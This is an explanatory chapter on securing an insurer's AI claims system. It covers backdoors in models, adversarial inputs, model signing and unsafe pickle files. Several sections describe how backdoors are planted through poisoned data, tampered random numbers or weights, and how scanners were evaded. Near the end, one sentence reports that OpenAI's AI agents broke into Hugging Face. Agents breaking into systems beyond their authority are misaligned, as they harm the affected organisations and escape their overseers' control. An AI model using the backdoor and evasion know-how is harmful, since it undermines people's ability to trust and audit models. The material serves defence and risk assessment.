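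In shared training, usually called federated learning, several organisations build one model without pooling their data. Each trains a copy on its own records and sends back the changes, and a coordinator averages them. If the insurer did this with four competitors, it would see their updates but not the claims behind them, so a dishonest competitor could send an update designed to corrupt the model. A cap on the size of each update helps, because with five equal participants, no one can move the average by more than a fifth of the cap in one round. But a dishonest participant can still shift the model a little in every round, and the cap also limits the influence of honest participants whose data are unusual.

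A less obvious way to corrupt a model is to tamper with the random numbers used in training. Training uses them to set the starting weights, to order the examples and, in a technique called dropout, to switch off parts of the network temporarily. *One RNG to Rule Them All* (Prabhu, Gan and Ghodsi, 2026) collects published attacks on all three uses. Attackers who changed the order of the examples lowered accuracy or planted backdoors. Manipulating the starting weights slowed training or made the model less accurate, and biasing dropout made it worse at recognising particular classes. In another attack, researchers tampered with the random noise used to certify that a model resists small changes to its input, and obtained a false certificate.

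Prabhu and colleagues also examined 13 machine-learning frameworks and libraries. These normally produce random numbers with a formula that starts from a value called a seed, and anyone who learns the seed can reproduce the whole sequence. Keras used a fixed piece of text as its default seed, and several others could fall back on the system clock. A clock that counts microseconds takes only ten million values in ten seconds, and a computer can try them all quickly. Predicting the numbers mainly threatens privacy, because some systems protect personal records by adding random noise. To corrupt a model, an attacker usually has to control the numbers, for instance through a tampered library.

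The safeguard RNGGuard replaces insecure random functions with safer ones while a program runs. In a test on a small image classifier, this raised the time for one pass through the training data from 15 to 22 seconds. Running statistical tests on the random numbers during training raised it to 132 seconds. Replacing the functions is practical for an organisation that trains its own models, but a customer can't tell whether a supplier has done it.

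### Backdoors that inspection cannot find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that a dishonest trainer can plant some backdoors that no practical inspection will find. In the paper's example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model that approves loans. The company can then sell applicants a service that tells them which small details to change so that the model always approves their loans.

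"Undetectable" has an exact meaning here. Let D be any program that examines a model and outputs 1 if it suspects a backdoor. The backdoor is undetectable if every D that runs in a feasible time satisfies

|Pr[D(backdoored model) = 1] − Pr[D(clean model) = 1]| ≤ ε,

where ε is negligibly small. Any such scanner therefore raises the alarm almost equally often on clean and backdoored models. "Feasible" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size.

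The paper has two main results, which rest on different assumptions. One applies to any classifier, but it assumes that secure digital signatures exist and that the examiner can only query the model, not read its weights. The altered model recognises inputs that carry a valid signature, and without the secret key nobody can feasibly find even one input on which it differs from the original.

The other result holds even if the examiner has the weights, the training data and the random numbers used in training. It covers only certain simple networks with one hidden layer of random features, and it assumes that particular mathematical problems, some also used in cryptography, are hard to solve. The dishonest trainer runs the agreed algorithm on the customer's data and tampers only with the random numbers. The tampered numbers look random to any feasible test, so the statistical checks in RNGGuard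 would not expose them.

For models like these, a better scanner will not help unless someone solves the underlying mathematical problems. But the second proof depends on the trainer choosing the random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that the customer could supply them instead, or several servers could generate them jointly, provided at least one server is honest. The trainer would also have to prove that it ran the agreed algorithm with those numbers, and producing that proof takes much more work than the training itself. The customer would also need to know which algorithm to ask for, and a company that is paying for expertise as well as computing power often doesn't.

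The theorem does not say that every backdoor is undetectable, and its second result does not cover large language models. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extends it to deeper networks that have a fixed, random first layer and limits on how much the other layers can stretch or shrink differences between inputs. Even an examiner with unlimited computing power could barely tell these backdoored networks from honestly trained ones. The dishonest training procedure again differs from the honest one only in how it generates random numbers for the first layer.

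Bogdanov and colleagues also describe a weakness in one of the 2022 backdoors designed to be undetectable even to examiners who can read the weights, and credit Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn with pointing it out. The proof of undetectability still holds, but the key gives its owner no real advantage, because someone without it can efficiently find inputs that fool the model better than the backdoor does.

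Choudhary and colleagues extended this kind of proof to image classifiers that people actually download. Three existing detectors did little better than guessing on their backdoored models. However, the proof compares the backdoored model with a copy of the clean model with random noise added. So a customer with a trusted copy of the original release could see that someone had changed the file, but not whether the change was harmless.

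*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) gives a more hopeful result for backdoors that enter only through the labels of poisoned examples. If an attacker uses m labelled examples to teach a model a secret rule for which inputs set off the backdoor, a defender with m comparable examples can learn the rule by running the same training procedure. The attacker therefore cannot install a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn this way.

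Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. For an easy secret rule, the attacker's models distinguished triggering inputs from other inputs with 86–94% accuracy, and the defender's reconstructions did so with 85–93% accuracy. For a hard rule, both were about 50% accurate, no better than guessing.

However, the defender needs examples that trigger the backdoor, and having the weights does not provide them, so the result would help the insurer more after an attack than before one. It also implies that a cryptographically protected backdoor must enter some other way, such as through the random numbers or direct changes to the weights. That strengthens the case for controlling how a model is made.

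### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A defender might be able to remove a backdoor that nobody can detect, much as people wash their hands without checking them for germs first. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) makes this comparison and credits it to Or Zamir, a coauthor of the 2022 theorem.

One example is a program that adds and subtracts whole numbers, wrapping around at some maximum, and gives wrong answers on 15% of inputs. To find x + y, the user picks a random number u, has the program compute x + u and y − u, and then has it add the two results, which cancels out u. An attacker who corrupted the answer to one particular sum gains little, because the user never requests that sum directly. All three answers are right with probability 0.85³ ≈ 0.61, so the majority answer from about 100 repetitions is wrong roughly 1% of the time at most.

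This works because a known rule connects the answer to one sum with the answers to others. The proofs cover tasks whose correct answers nearly follow a linear or polynomial formula, or certain simple logical functions such as shallow decision trees. No such rule connects the validity of one insurance claim to that of a randomly chosen one. The researchers call their results preliminary evidence that the approach could work for real models.

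More practical methods have weaker guarantees. *BackFlush* (2026) reports cutting the attack success rate from 95–99% to below 1% without knowing the trigger, the signal that sets off the backdoor. The triggers included typos, repeated words and phrases. Ordinary fine-tuning is less dependable. Choudhary and colleagues found that it weakened their backdoors much more in some models than in others, and the 2022 theorem paper shows that backdoors based on signatures can survive further training. A customer who doesn't know the trigger cannot directly confirm that any of these methods worked.

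### Scanning downloaded models

Many real backdoors are probably much cruder than the ones in the theorems, and scanners can find some of them. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) presents a scanner from Microsoft that needs the model's files but no knowledge of the trigger or its effect. Backdoored language models tend to memorise the examples that taught them the backdoor, so the scanner gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and collects what it writes. It then looks for repeated fragments in this output and checks whether any of them changes the model's behaviour in a way characteristic of a trigger.

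Two other recent scanners compare the suspect model with models the auditor already trusts. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) looks for tokens to which fine-tuning has made the weights unusually sensitive, without running the suspect model. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) trains a clean model to imitate the suspect model's internal activity on ordinary prompts, then looks for prompts where the two still differ. A hidden behaviour should show up as a difference because the clean model could not learn it from prompts that didn't trigger it.

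| Scanner | What the auditor needs | Detection | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bullwinkel and colleagues | The model's files | 36 of 41 models with a fixed malicious reply; 5 of 6 that write insecure code | None on 13 clean models |
| Khilar | The files, the original base model and about five clean fine-tuned versions of it | 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models | 2 of 6 clean models trained with a different recipe; none of 6 after a correction |
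| Haselhorst and colleagues | The files, a clean reference model and a broad set of prompts | Ranks suspicious prompts; no overall detection rate | No overall rate |

These figures are encouraging, but they come from a narrow set of models. All 41 models with a fixed reply had the same trigger and the same reply, and Bullwinkel and colleagues made 39 of them, so their scanner may do worse on backdoors of a different design. Thirteen clean models are too few to show that false alarms are rare. A scanner that wrongly flags 20% of clean models would still flag none of 13 about one time in 18 (0.8¹³ ≈ 0.055).

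The false-alarm rate matters most to someone who scans many models. Suppose one model in 1,000 on a public site has a backdoor, and a scanner wrongly flags 5% of clean models. Scanning 1,000 models would flag about 50 clean ones and probably the backdoored one. The site's staff could review that many, especially if the scanner also outputs a suspected trigger for them to test.

Bullwinkel and colleagues compared their scanner with two earlier ones, BAIT and ICLScan. Among backdoored versions of one model with 8 billion parameters, their scanner detected 83%, BAIT 77% and ICLScan 42%. BAIT is designed for backdoors that produce a fixed reply, and ICLScan requires the auditor to know what the backdoor does. Bullwinkel's team had made most of the tested models itself, so an independent test would be more convincing.

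Attackers who know about a scanner can sometimes defeat it. Khilar trained eight models with an added penalty for showing the signs the scanner looks for. The scanner identified none of their triggers, while the backdoors worked every time and ordinary accuracy stayed the same. Haselhorst and colleagues tried this kind of attack on their own method and could not suppress the signal without weakening the backdoor. That is a better result, but they tested only one natural strategy. Their pool of prompts also included a few groups deliberately chosen to be close to the triggers, which made detection easier.

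Model size is another problem. Khilar's main results come from models with fewer than half a billion parameters, and Khilar quotes the conclusion of TrojAI, a US government research programme, that weight analysis "degrades significantly on large, complex architectures".

Triggers that depend on meaning instead of exact words are even harder to find. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to recover triggers such as a statement about what year it is. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings, even though they knew what the backdoor did. Microsoft recommends using its own scanner as one part of a broader defence (*Detecting backdoored language models at scale*, 2026). The scanner works best when the trigger produces a fixed reply, and it cannot examine a model that the customer can only access over the internet.

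The insurer can use Microsoft's scanner because it has the model's files. It should probably scan the model before fine-tuning it to answer only "pay" or "refer to staff", because one sign the scanner looks for is that the model's output becomes unusually predictable, and a model with two possible answers is already predictable. A clean result would be evidence against a crude backdoor, but only weak evidence against one planted by a supplier who had tested the model against the same scanner before releasing it.

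### What a signature proves

A supplier can sign a model by hashing the file and, in effect, encrypting the hash with a private key that only the supplier holds. Anyone with the matching public key can then check that the supplier released the file and that nobody has changed it since. A hash on its own gives the same assurance only if the customer gets it from a source the attacker does not control, because someone who can replace a model on a download site can usually replace the hash posted beside it.

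Neither check shows that the release was clean. If the dishonest trainer in *BadNets* had signed the backdoored network, the signature would still be valid. Prabhu and colleagues make a similar point about Sigstore, a service for signing software, and in-toto, which records the steps that produced it. Both protect against tampering but not against insecure code that a library's own developers wrote.

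Signing is still worth asking for, because it rules out tampering by anyone between the supplier and the customer. Batzolis and colleagues report that many models reach users without any integrity check, partly because no signing standard is widely used. They also warn that attackers can steal signing keys and forge an AI bill of materials, the list of what went into a model. Automatic updates add another risk, because a new version can arrive through a trusted channel without anyone reviewing it.

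A signature also covers only one exact file. Many organisations quantise a model, which means storing its numbers less precisely so that it runs on cheaper hardware. Batzolis and colleagues note that a model can look harmless at full precision and behave differently once quantised. If the insurer quantises its model, it should record a new hash and repeat its tests on the quantised file.

### Training in-house, buying or downloading

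Training a model in-house gives an organisation the most control. It chooses the code, the random numbers and the people with access, and it can record each step. It still relies on outside libraries and has to guard against its own staff. In-house training may well be the best choice for a small fraud detector that learns from a few hundred thousand claims. Few insurers could afford to train a capable language model from scratch, and one that tried might make more mistakes than an experienced supplier.

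A buyer can ask for assurances instead. A useful contract would require signed releases, a record of the training data and code, notice of every change, and access for an independent auditor during training, because an auditor who arrives later sees only what the supplier chose to keep. The buyer could also ask to supply the random numbers, but this adds little without proof that the supplier used them. Small customers will often have to accept the supplier's standard terms, though a large one may get terms like these. A contract also makes the supplier liable for damage, which may deter dishonesty even where nobody can detect it.

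Downloading a public model and retesting it costs the least and gives the customer files to scan, but it reveals the least about how the model was made. Retesting finds ordinary weaknesses and crude backdoors, but *BadNets* showed that a backdoored model can pass any test that does not include its trigger. This option therefore suits systems in which a wrong output can do little harm.

The insurer has already downloaded its model and would probably keep it, because it limits automatic payments to £1,000 per claim and can also limit the daily total. If it raised the per-claim limit to £50,000, it could more easily justify paying for a supplier whose training process can be audited. In either case, it should choose a named supplier with a reputation to lose rather than an anonymous account, even if the anonymous account's model scores slightly better.

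### A model requirement for the insurer

The insurer cannot write a testable requirement that its supplier be honest, because no test of the finished file could settle the question. It can write one against everyone who handles the model after its release:

An attacker who can replace files on the download site or in the insurer's storage must not be able to get an unapproved model into the claims system. This requirement assumes that the attacker has neither the supplier's signing key nor the right to approve models. Before each release, testers who did not build the loading process try to load 20 unapproved files into a copy of the system. These include the approved model with one number changed, an older genuine version and a model signed with an unknown key. The release goes ahead only if the copy rejects all 20.

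To meet this requirement, two employees check the supplier's signature and approve the model, and the insurer records its hash. They approve the new file in the same way after any fine-tuning or quantisation. The system computes the hash each time it loads a model and stops if it doesn't match the approved hash. The test should include the older version because its signature is still valid, so a system that checked only signatures would accept it, along with any flaw the supplier has since fixed.

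Twenty files are enough here because a hash comparison gives the same result every time, and the testers only need to try each way someone might get around it. The requirement on manipulated claims needed 300 attempts because a model's response to a new document is uncertain, so the testers have to estimate a rate.

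## Making decisions hold against crafted inputs

Even when the insurer runs exactly the model it approved, a claimant can fool it with a carefully chosen input. Suppose the insurer now asks for photographs of the damage, and an image model adapted from a public one decides whether they support the claim. A claimant with an undamaged car will look for a photograph that the model will mistake for evidence of damage.

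### Why accurate models fail on chosen inputs

Part of the reason is that a picture contains so many values. Image models often work on pictures of 224 by 224 pixels, each with a red, a green and a blue value, which makes 150,528 values. A simple model might calculate a "damage" score by adding up these values, counting half of them as negative. Small random changes to the values would mostly cancel out, but an attacker who chooses the direction of each change can make changes of the same size all push the score one way, moving it about √150,528 ≈ 388 times as far. A change too faint for people to see can then reverse the answer. Real networks are more complicated, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued in 2014 that they behave enough like such a sum for small changes to build up.

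Models also use whatever patterns helped during training, including ones that people would ignore. If most damaged cars in the insurer's past claims stood in repair yards, the model may have learned to recognise repair yards. It would still do well on test photographs from the same source.

The most studied attacks alter a picture so slightly that people see no difference. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, tested a model that answers questions about pictures. It scored about 55% on ordinary pictures and zero under the strongest attack, which changed no colour value by more than 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. The attacker had full access to the model.

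Attackers can sometimes manage without that access, because crafted pictures often fool models other than the one they were made for (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, 2016). *On Success and Simplicity* (2026) used pictures and captions crafted on a public model to attack four small commercial models. One attack succeeded about 69% of the time on two GPT-4.1 models, and 33% and 47% of the time on two GPT-5 models. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) shows assistants from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic describing a crafted picture of a panda as a dog, but these are selected examples and give no success rate.

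Physical attacks put an object in front of the camera instead of editing the image. Vassilev and colleagues mention cases in which autonomous vehicles swerved into oncoming lanes, models misclassified stop signs as speed-limit signs, and high-security systems misidentified people wearing glasses. These attacks are harder because the object has to work from different distances and in different light, but the insurer cannot catch them by checking whether somebody edited the photograph.

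An input can also be unusual without containing any hidden change. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, used an image generator to make 1,008 odd pictures on which two classifiers disagreed, such as whether a picture showed a lion or a race car. All four classifiers in the study had been trained to resist small changes. They matched the choices of 60 people between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time, while the majority choice of other people matched them about 86% of the time.

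The result for the four classifiers is weaker evidence than it looks, because when two models disagree over two options, a person has to agree with exactly one of them, so the models' average agreement with people must be 50%. Reznik and colleagues also tested 17 robust models that were not used to make the pictures, which is a fairer comparison. These models agreed with people 67% of the time, while people agreed with one another 81% of the time.

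### Image classifiers since 2013

Szegedy and colleagues reported in 2013 that tiny changes to an image could make classifiers mislabel it. Researchers now track progress mainly through robust accuracy, the share of test images that a model still classifies correctly after an attack has changed them within a fixed limit. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, measures it with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks.

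*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared the leaderboard's models with ordinary ones. The best robust models on its three main tests, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, all come from *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024). The first two tests contain very small pictures in 10 and 100 classes, and ImageNet has larger pictures in 1,000 classes.

| Test | Largest change to each colour value | Best robust accuracy | Same model on ordinary pictures | Best ordinary model |
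|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8 steps of 255 | 75.3% | 93.6% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8 steps of 255 | 44.8% | 75.1% | 96.1% |
| ImageNet | 4 steps of 255 | 62.1% | 78.8% | 91.0% |

On ImageNet, the best model on the leaderboard classifies 62% of attacked pictures correctly, compared with 79% of ordinary ones, so the attack lowers its accuracy by about 17 percentage points. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports higher accuracy, with 71.0% on attacked pictures under the same limit and 83.9% on ordinary ones. This is progress, but only against faint changes to a file. The scores do not measure resistance to objects in the scene or to unusual pictures.

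### Superhuman Go programs and weak opponents

In the board game Go, players take turns placing stones and capture the other side's stones by surrounding them. Every move must be legal, so an attacker cannot make hidden changes to the board and can only play unusual moves. The best programs play far better than people, so Go is a good test of whether skill alone makes a system robust.

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an opponent trained to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. The opponent loses to amateurs, but it won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, even when KataGo searched deeply enough to be superhuman. It lets KataGo build a ring-shaped group of stones and then captures the group, which works because KataGo misjudges how safe such groups are. Human experts have beaten KataGo with the same strategy.

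Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defenses in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*. The first was already in use, since KataGo's developer had added positions from the attack to its training games. For the second, the researchers put another version of KataGo through nine rounds in which an attacker looked for weaknesses and KataGo learned to defend against them. For the third, they built a Go program on a different kind of neural network, in case the original design caused the weakness. They then trained new opponents to beat each program.

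| Repair | Positions the program searched per move | Win rate of a newly trained opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Training on known losing positions (December 2023 version) | 512 | 91% |
| The same version | 4,096 | 65% |
| Training on more such positions (May 2024 version) | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% |
| The same version | 65,536 | 42% |
| A different kind of network | 65,536 | 78% |

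Rows for the same version involve different opponents, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of search. More search did help against some attacks. The opponent with an 81% win rate after the nine rounds won only 4% of games when the program searched 4,096 positions per move.

The repairs worked well against known attacks. In the nine rounds, the program quickly learned to beat each opponent more than 95% of the time when it searched 256 positions. But most of the successful new opponents used variations on the ring, which people find no harder to answer than the original. The one exception won 91% of games by tricking the program into giving away two stones. Training that opponent took only 6% of the computing power used to train the program it beat.

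If the insurer trained its photo check on every fake that staff discover, the check would probably stop exact repeats, but the Go result suggests that a claimant might get past it with a slightly different fake. The Go programs may have weaknesses that image models do not share, however. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the programs fail because they learn by playing against themselves and rarely encounter strange strategies.

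### Adversarial training

The nine rounds in the Go study are a form of adversarial training, which means training a model on inputs crafted to fool it. For an image classifier, the procedure is:

1. Take a batch of training pictures with their correct labels.
2. For each picture, search for the permitted change that increases the model's error the most.
3. Adjust the model to reduce its error on the changed pictures.
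4. Repeat with the next batch, searching again because the model is now different.

In symbols, training looks for the model parameters θ that solve

min over θ of the average of [ max over permitted δ of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ],

where x is a picture, y its label, δ the change and L the error. The inner maximum stands for the attacker and the outer minimum for the developer.

The search adds a lot of computation to training. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) report that a training step with the usual ten-step search takes nine times as much computation as a normal one. Wang and colleagues saved computation by starting with smaller pictures and weaker attacks and finishing with a short period of full-strength training. Their largest model still needed about 12 times as much computation as the previous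 best.

More computation alone will not solve the problem. Bartoldson and colleagues predicted that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 would level off near 90%. They estimated that reaching human performance with current methods would take 25,000 leading AI chips about 3,000 years.

The protection is also strongest against the kind of change used in training. Wang and colleagues trained their best model against small changes to every colour value. When an attack could make larger changes to fewer values, the model's robust accuracy fell from 71.0% to 46.7%.

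The results of adversarial training also depend on the model it starts from. Malik and colleagues applied it to a standard model that answers questions about pictures. The model's score on ordinary pictures fell from 54.5% to 36.5%, and it still scored zero under the strongest attack. When they started with an image component that was already robust, the same training raised the score under attack from 25.9% to 30.2% and lowered the score on ordinary pictures from 51.9% to 49.4%. The insurer should therefore look for a robust public model to adapt before it tries to make its current one robust.

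### A guarantee from randomised smoothing

Adversarial training comes without a guarantee, because a better search might find a change that the test missed. Randomised smoothing does offer one, for a limited kind of change. The system makes many copies of a picture, adds different random noise to each, classifies them all and returns the most common label. If at least a share p of noisy copies would get that label, and p is more than half, no change smaller than

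R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

can alter the result of the vote. Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution, which converts a share into a number of standard deviations. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99,

R = 0.5 × 2.326 ≈ 1.16.

The guarantee works because changing a picture by a distance r moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by the same distance. In the worst case, the winning label's share falls from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ). In this example, a change of size 1 could reduce the share from 99% to about 63%, which is still a majority. The guarantee ends at a change of size 1.16, where the share could fall to 50%.

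The distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, with colour values running from 0 to 1. If an attacker changes all 150,528 values equally, a distance of 1.16 allows each to move by about 0.003, less than one of the 255 steps. The ImageNet attacks on the leaderboard may move every value by four steps, which gives a distance of about 6.1, far outside the guarantee. A CIFAR picture has only 3,072 values, so the same distance of 1.16 allows about five steps each.

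A radius of 1.16 covers changing one colour value from 0 to 1, but not turning a single black pixel white, which is a distance of √3 ≈ 1.73. A sticker on the car or a different camera angle would normally change the image by much more. The guarantee also applies to wrong answers, so if the photo check mistakes a shadow for a dent, smoothing only keeps small changes from altering that answer.

The system has to estimate p from a limited number of copies. To be 99.9% confident that p is at least 99%, it must run the model on 688 copies of one photograph and get the same label every time, since 0.99⁶⁸⁸ ≈ 0.001. The noise in this example is also heavy, and a classifier that can cope with it may miss a fine scratch. Less noise would preserve the scratch but shrink the radius for the same p. The noise must also be properly random, so tampering with it could produce the false certificate that Prabhu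 and colleagues mention.

Adding noise can help even without the vote. Malik and colleagues found that it raised an unprotected model's performance under attack from near zero to about the level of robust models, even when the attacker knew that the defender would add noise. They did not extend this finding to attackers who know everything and adapt fully, and adaptive attacks have defeated many published defences.

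### Whether robustness must cost accuracy

Tsipras and colleagues argued in 2019 that the conflict between robustness and accuracy is inherent. In a simplified version of their argument, a model can use one strong cue that is right 90% of the time and that an attacker cannot alter. It can also use 101 independent weak cues, each right 60% of the time, that an attacker can reverse with small changes. A majority vote of the weak cues is right about 98% of the time, so a model trained only for accuracy will rely on them, and an attacker can make it wrong every time. A model that uses only the strong cue is right 90% of the time with or without an attack, but no model can exceed 90% on ordinary inputs without using cues that the attacker controls.

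The conclusion depends on no strong cue being as accurate as the weak ones together, and real pictures may contain such a cue. In 2022, Pang and colleagues argued that accuracy and robustness could be reconciled with a better definition of robustness. Under the usual definition, a model must give the same label after every permitted change, even one that makes the picture look like something else. A small study by Bartoldson and colleagues gave some support to this objection. People's answers matched the original labels for only about 90% of attacked CIFAR-10 pictures, because roughly a tenth of the pictures no longer fitted those labels.

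Robust models are usually less accurate on ordinary pictures. Bunzel compared 184 of them with ordinary models of the same or a similar design. The robust models scored an average of 8.5 percentage points lower on ImageNet and 17.5 lower on CIFAR-100. Most of the CIFAR-100 comparisons used a similar design because no exact match was available. Where one was, the gap was 14.0 points. At least one robust model scored 0.39 points higher on ImageNet than its ordinary counterpart. Some of the ordinary ImageNet models were trained with older methods, so the typical gap there may be larger than 8.5 points.

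Wang and colleagues provide the best experimental evidence that the accuracy lost by making a model robust can shrink. As they moved to larger models and more data, accuracy on ordinary pictures rose from 73.0% to 83.3%, and robust accuracy on a simpler test rose from 52.5% to 68.2%. Their best model's ordinary accuracy of 83.9% is above the median of the ordinary ImageNet models that Bunzel lists (82.6%), though 7 points below the best. But a billion extra pictures would also help an ordinary model, so these results do not show that a model can be made robust without losing accuracy.

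With current methods, robustness probably reduces accuracy when the model and data stay the same. Whether it must do so in principle matters less to the insurer. If the photo check's accuracy fell by 8.5 percentage points on the 500 claims that the insurer pays automatically each day, it would make about 42 more mistakes a day. If every mistake sent an honest claim to staff for a ten-minute review, the reviews would take seven hours a day. That extra work could be worthwhile to stop a common fraud, but not one that nobody has attempted and that a payment limit already contains.

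### Safeguards outside the model

A second sensor helps if the same trick is unlikely to fool both. A depth sensor measures the shape of a dent, so it would not register a painted one. If a fake gets past each of two independent checks 10% of the time, it gets past both only 1% of the time, but if the same fakes fool both, the rate stays near 10%. Running two image models on one photograph is a weak version of this safeguard, because a picture crafted to fool one model often fools others. A depth sensor in the claimant's own phone is also less useful to the insurer, because the claimant may be able to forge both readings. An inspection by a garage that the insurer chooses would be more independent, but slower and more expensive.

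The system can also send uncertain cases to staff instead of deciding them. If it referred 5% of the claims it now pays automatically, staff would have 25 more to review each day. Referral should catch many blurred or strange photographs. It is less reliable against crafted photographs, because an attacker can aim for a confident wrong answer. Comparing two models and referring disagreements would have caught all of Reznik and colleagues' pictures, but only because they chose pictures on which two models disagreed. An attacker who knew about the comparison would look for pictures that both models get wrong.

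Limiting queries slows attackers who learn by trial and error. In an example from OWASP's *Input threats*, an attack that needs 10,000 attempts takes about a week at one per minute, which gives the owner time to notice. The insurer could be much stricter and accept only three photographs per claim, since honest customers rarely need more. It should also hide the model's confidence score, which an attacker could use to see whether each attempt was getting closer. OWASP warns that attackers can use several accounts, that some physical attacks need only tens of queries, and that attacks prepared on a similar model, such as the public one the insurer adapted, need none.

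The insurer does not need a learned model for some decisions. Ordinary software can check that a policy was valid on the day of the accident, or that an approved garage issued the invoice. A claimant can still forge an invoice, but faint changes to a photograph cannot affect a rule that does not use the photograph. However, many valid claims will not fit the rules, and staff will have to handle them. A rule is usually the better choice where a reliable record exists, and the insurer can keep the image model for sorting the remaining claims.

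### A requirement for the photo checks

The requirement has to cover edited files, staged scenes and unusual views separately, because a claimant will use whichever works best:

An insurer's automatic claims check must resist a claimant who can edit photographs or arrange the scene, has the public model that the insurer adapted but not the insurer's own version, and may send three photographs per claim. The claimant must not be able to get automatic payment for undamaged property in more than 2% of claims by any one of these methods: small digital changes, objects placed in the scene, or unusual views. Before each release, testers who did not build the check use each method to submit 150 claims for undamaged property to a copy that cannot pay out. The release goes ahead only if the copy approves none of these claims and still approves at least 180 of 200 genuine ones.

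By the same calculation as for the 300 invalid claims, a method that works 2% of the time has only about a 5% chance of failing in all 150 attempts and going unnoticed. With 50 attempts per method, or 150 in total, that chance rises to about 36%. The test includes 200 genuine claims because otherwise a check that sent every photograph to staff would pass.

Staging the scenes takes the most time, about 50 hours for 150 scenes at 20 minutes each. The testers can reuse the photographs for later releases, but they should replace some each time so that the developers cannot train the model to recognise them. They should also add variations on any new fake that staff discover, since most of the opponents that beat the repaired Go programs used variations on a known attack.

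## Securing the platform that stores and runs the model

An intruder who controls the computer running the photo check could cause the insurer to pay false claims without changing the model, even if the check had passed all its tests. In *GPUBreach*, Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026) took control of the memory of a graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that does most of the arithmetic in AI models. They changed one step in the code of a standard NVIDIA maths library held in that memory, and the accuracy of models that used the library fell from as much as 80% to 0%. A hash check on the model file would not have detected the attack, because the file was intact.

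### Model files that can run code

Some model files contain instructions for rebuilding the model, which the computer carries out when it opens the file. The best-known format of this kind is pickle, Python's built-in way of saving objects. Malicious instructions in a pickle file run with the permissions of whoever opens it, before anyone uses the model. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li et al., 2025) reports that researchers have found pickle models that steal credentials or give an outsider remote control of the machine. These models were on Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models.

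The missing requirement is that opening a model must never run code chosen by its supplier. Safetensors, a format that Hugging Face released in 2022, meets this requirement by storing only the model's weights. Many developers still use pickle, a format that can run such code when a file is opened. In March 2025, Kellas and colleagues examined 16,661 repositories (each a model's page and files) with at least 1,000 downloads a month, and 44.9% contained pickle files. Repositories that offered only pickle received more than 400 million downloads a month.

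*DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) found pickle in only 929 of 10,023 popular repositories, or 9.3%. It covered only repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026, whereas Kellas and colleagues included older ones, so the difference between the two figures does not measure a decline. Newer models probably use pickle less often, but when developers convert a model to Safetensors, they often leave the pickle version beside it, and a user can still download that version by mistake.

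Scanners look for dangerous instructions before anyone opens a file. Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* (2025) reports 352,000 "unsafe/suspicious" issues across 51,700 models, found by scanning 4.47 million model versions. The company sells model scanning, and its total does not separate attacks from code that merely looks risky. That distinction matters because PickleScan, the scanner that Hugging Face uses, flagged 177 of the 706 harmless files in a test by Qin and colleagues. Those 706 appear to include all 21 files that Hugging Face had labelled unsafe in the popular repositories.

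Scanners also miss attacks. PickleScan and two others could not process any of the files in one group of malicious models. Qin and colleagues' scanner caught all 92 malicious models in a larger test and wrongly flagged 0.7% of 959 harmless ones, but they had assembled the test set themselves.

Another approach is to let a pickle file use only operations on an approved list. PyTorch now does this by default. Kellas and colleagues sampled 1,426 repositories that offered only pickle and found that 15.4% contained a model that PyTorch's safe loader would refuse. Some library developers turn the protection off so that their users' models will load. Kellas and colleagues' own loader builds a separate list for each library from its source code. In their test, it blocked all 84 malicious models but also refused about a fifth of the 252 harmless ones. It added about 2.62% to loading time.

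The insurer can avoid most of this by accepting only Safetensors files. Banning pickle alone would not be enough, because *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (2025) lists several other model formats that can carry code, including joblib, dill and HDF5. If the supplier offers only a pickle file, the insurer can convert it once on an isolated machine that holds no passwords, then approve the converted copy, although conversion won't remove a backdoor in the weights.

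The insurer should also run the model from its own stored copy instead of downloading it each time the system starts. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concerns a July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's AI agents. The break-in mattered far beyond one company because so many systems get their models from that site.

### One unsafe pattern in many serving programs

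A serving program loads a model and answers requests to it. Large models often run as several processes that send each other messages. In Meta's framework for its Llama models, the program that received some of these messages opened them with Python's pickle module, which can run code contained in a message, and did not check who had sent them. Anyone who could connect to that program could therefore run code on the server.

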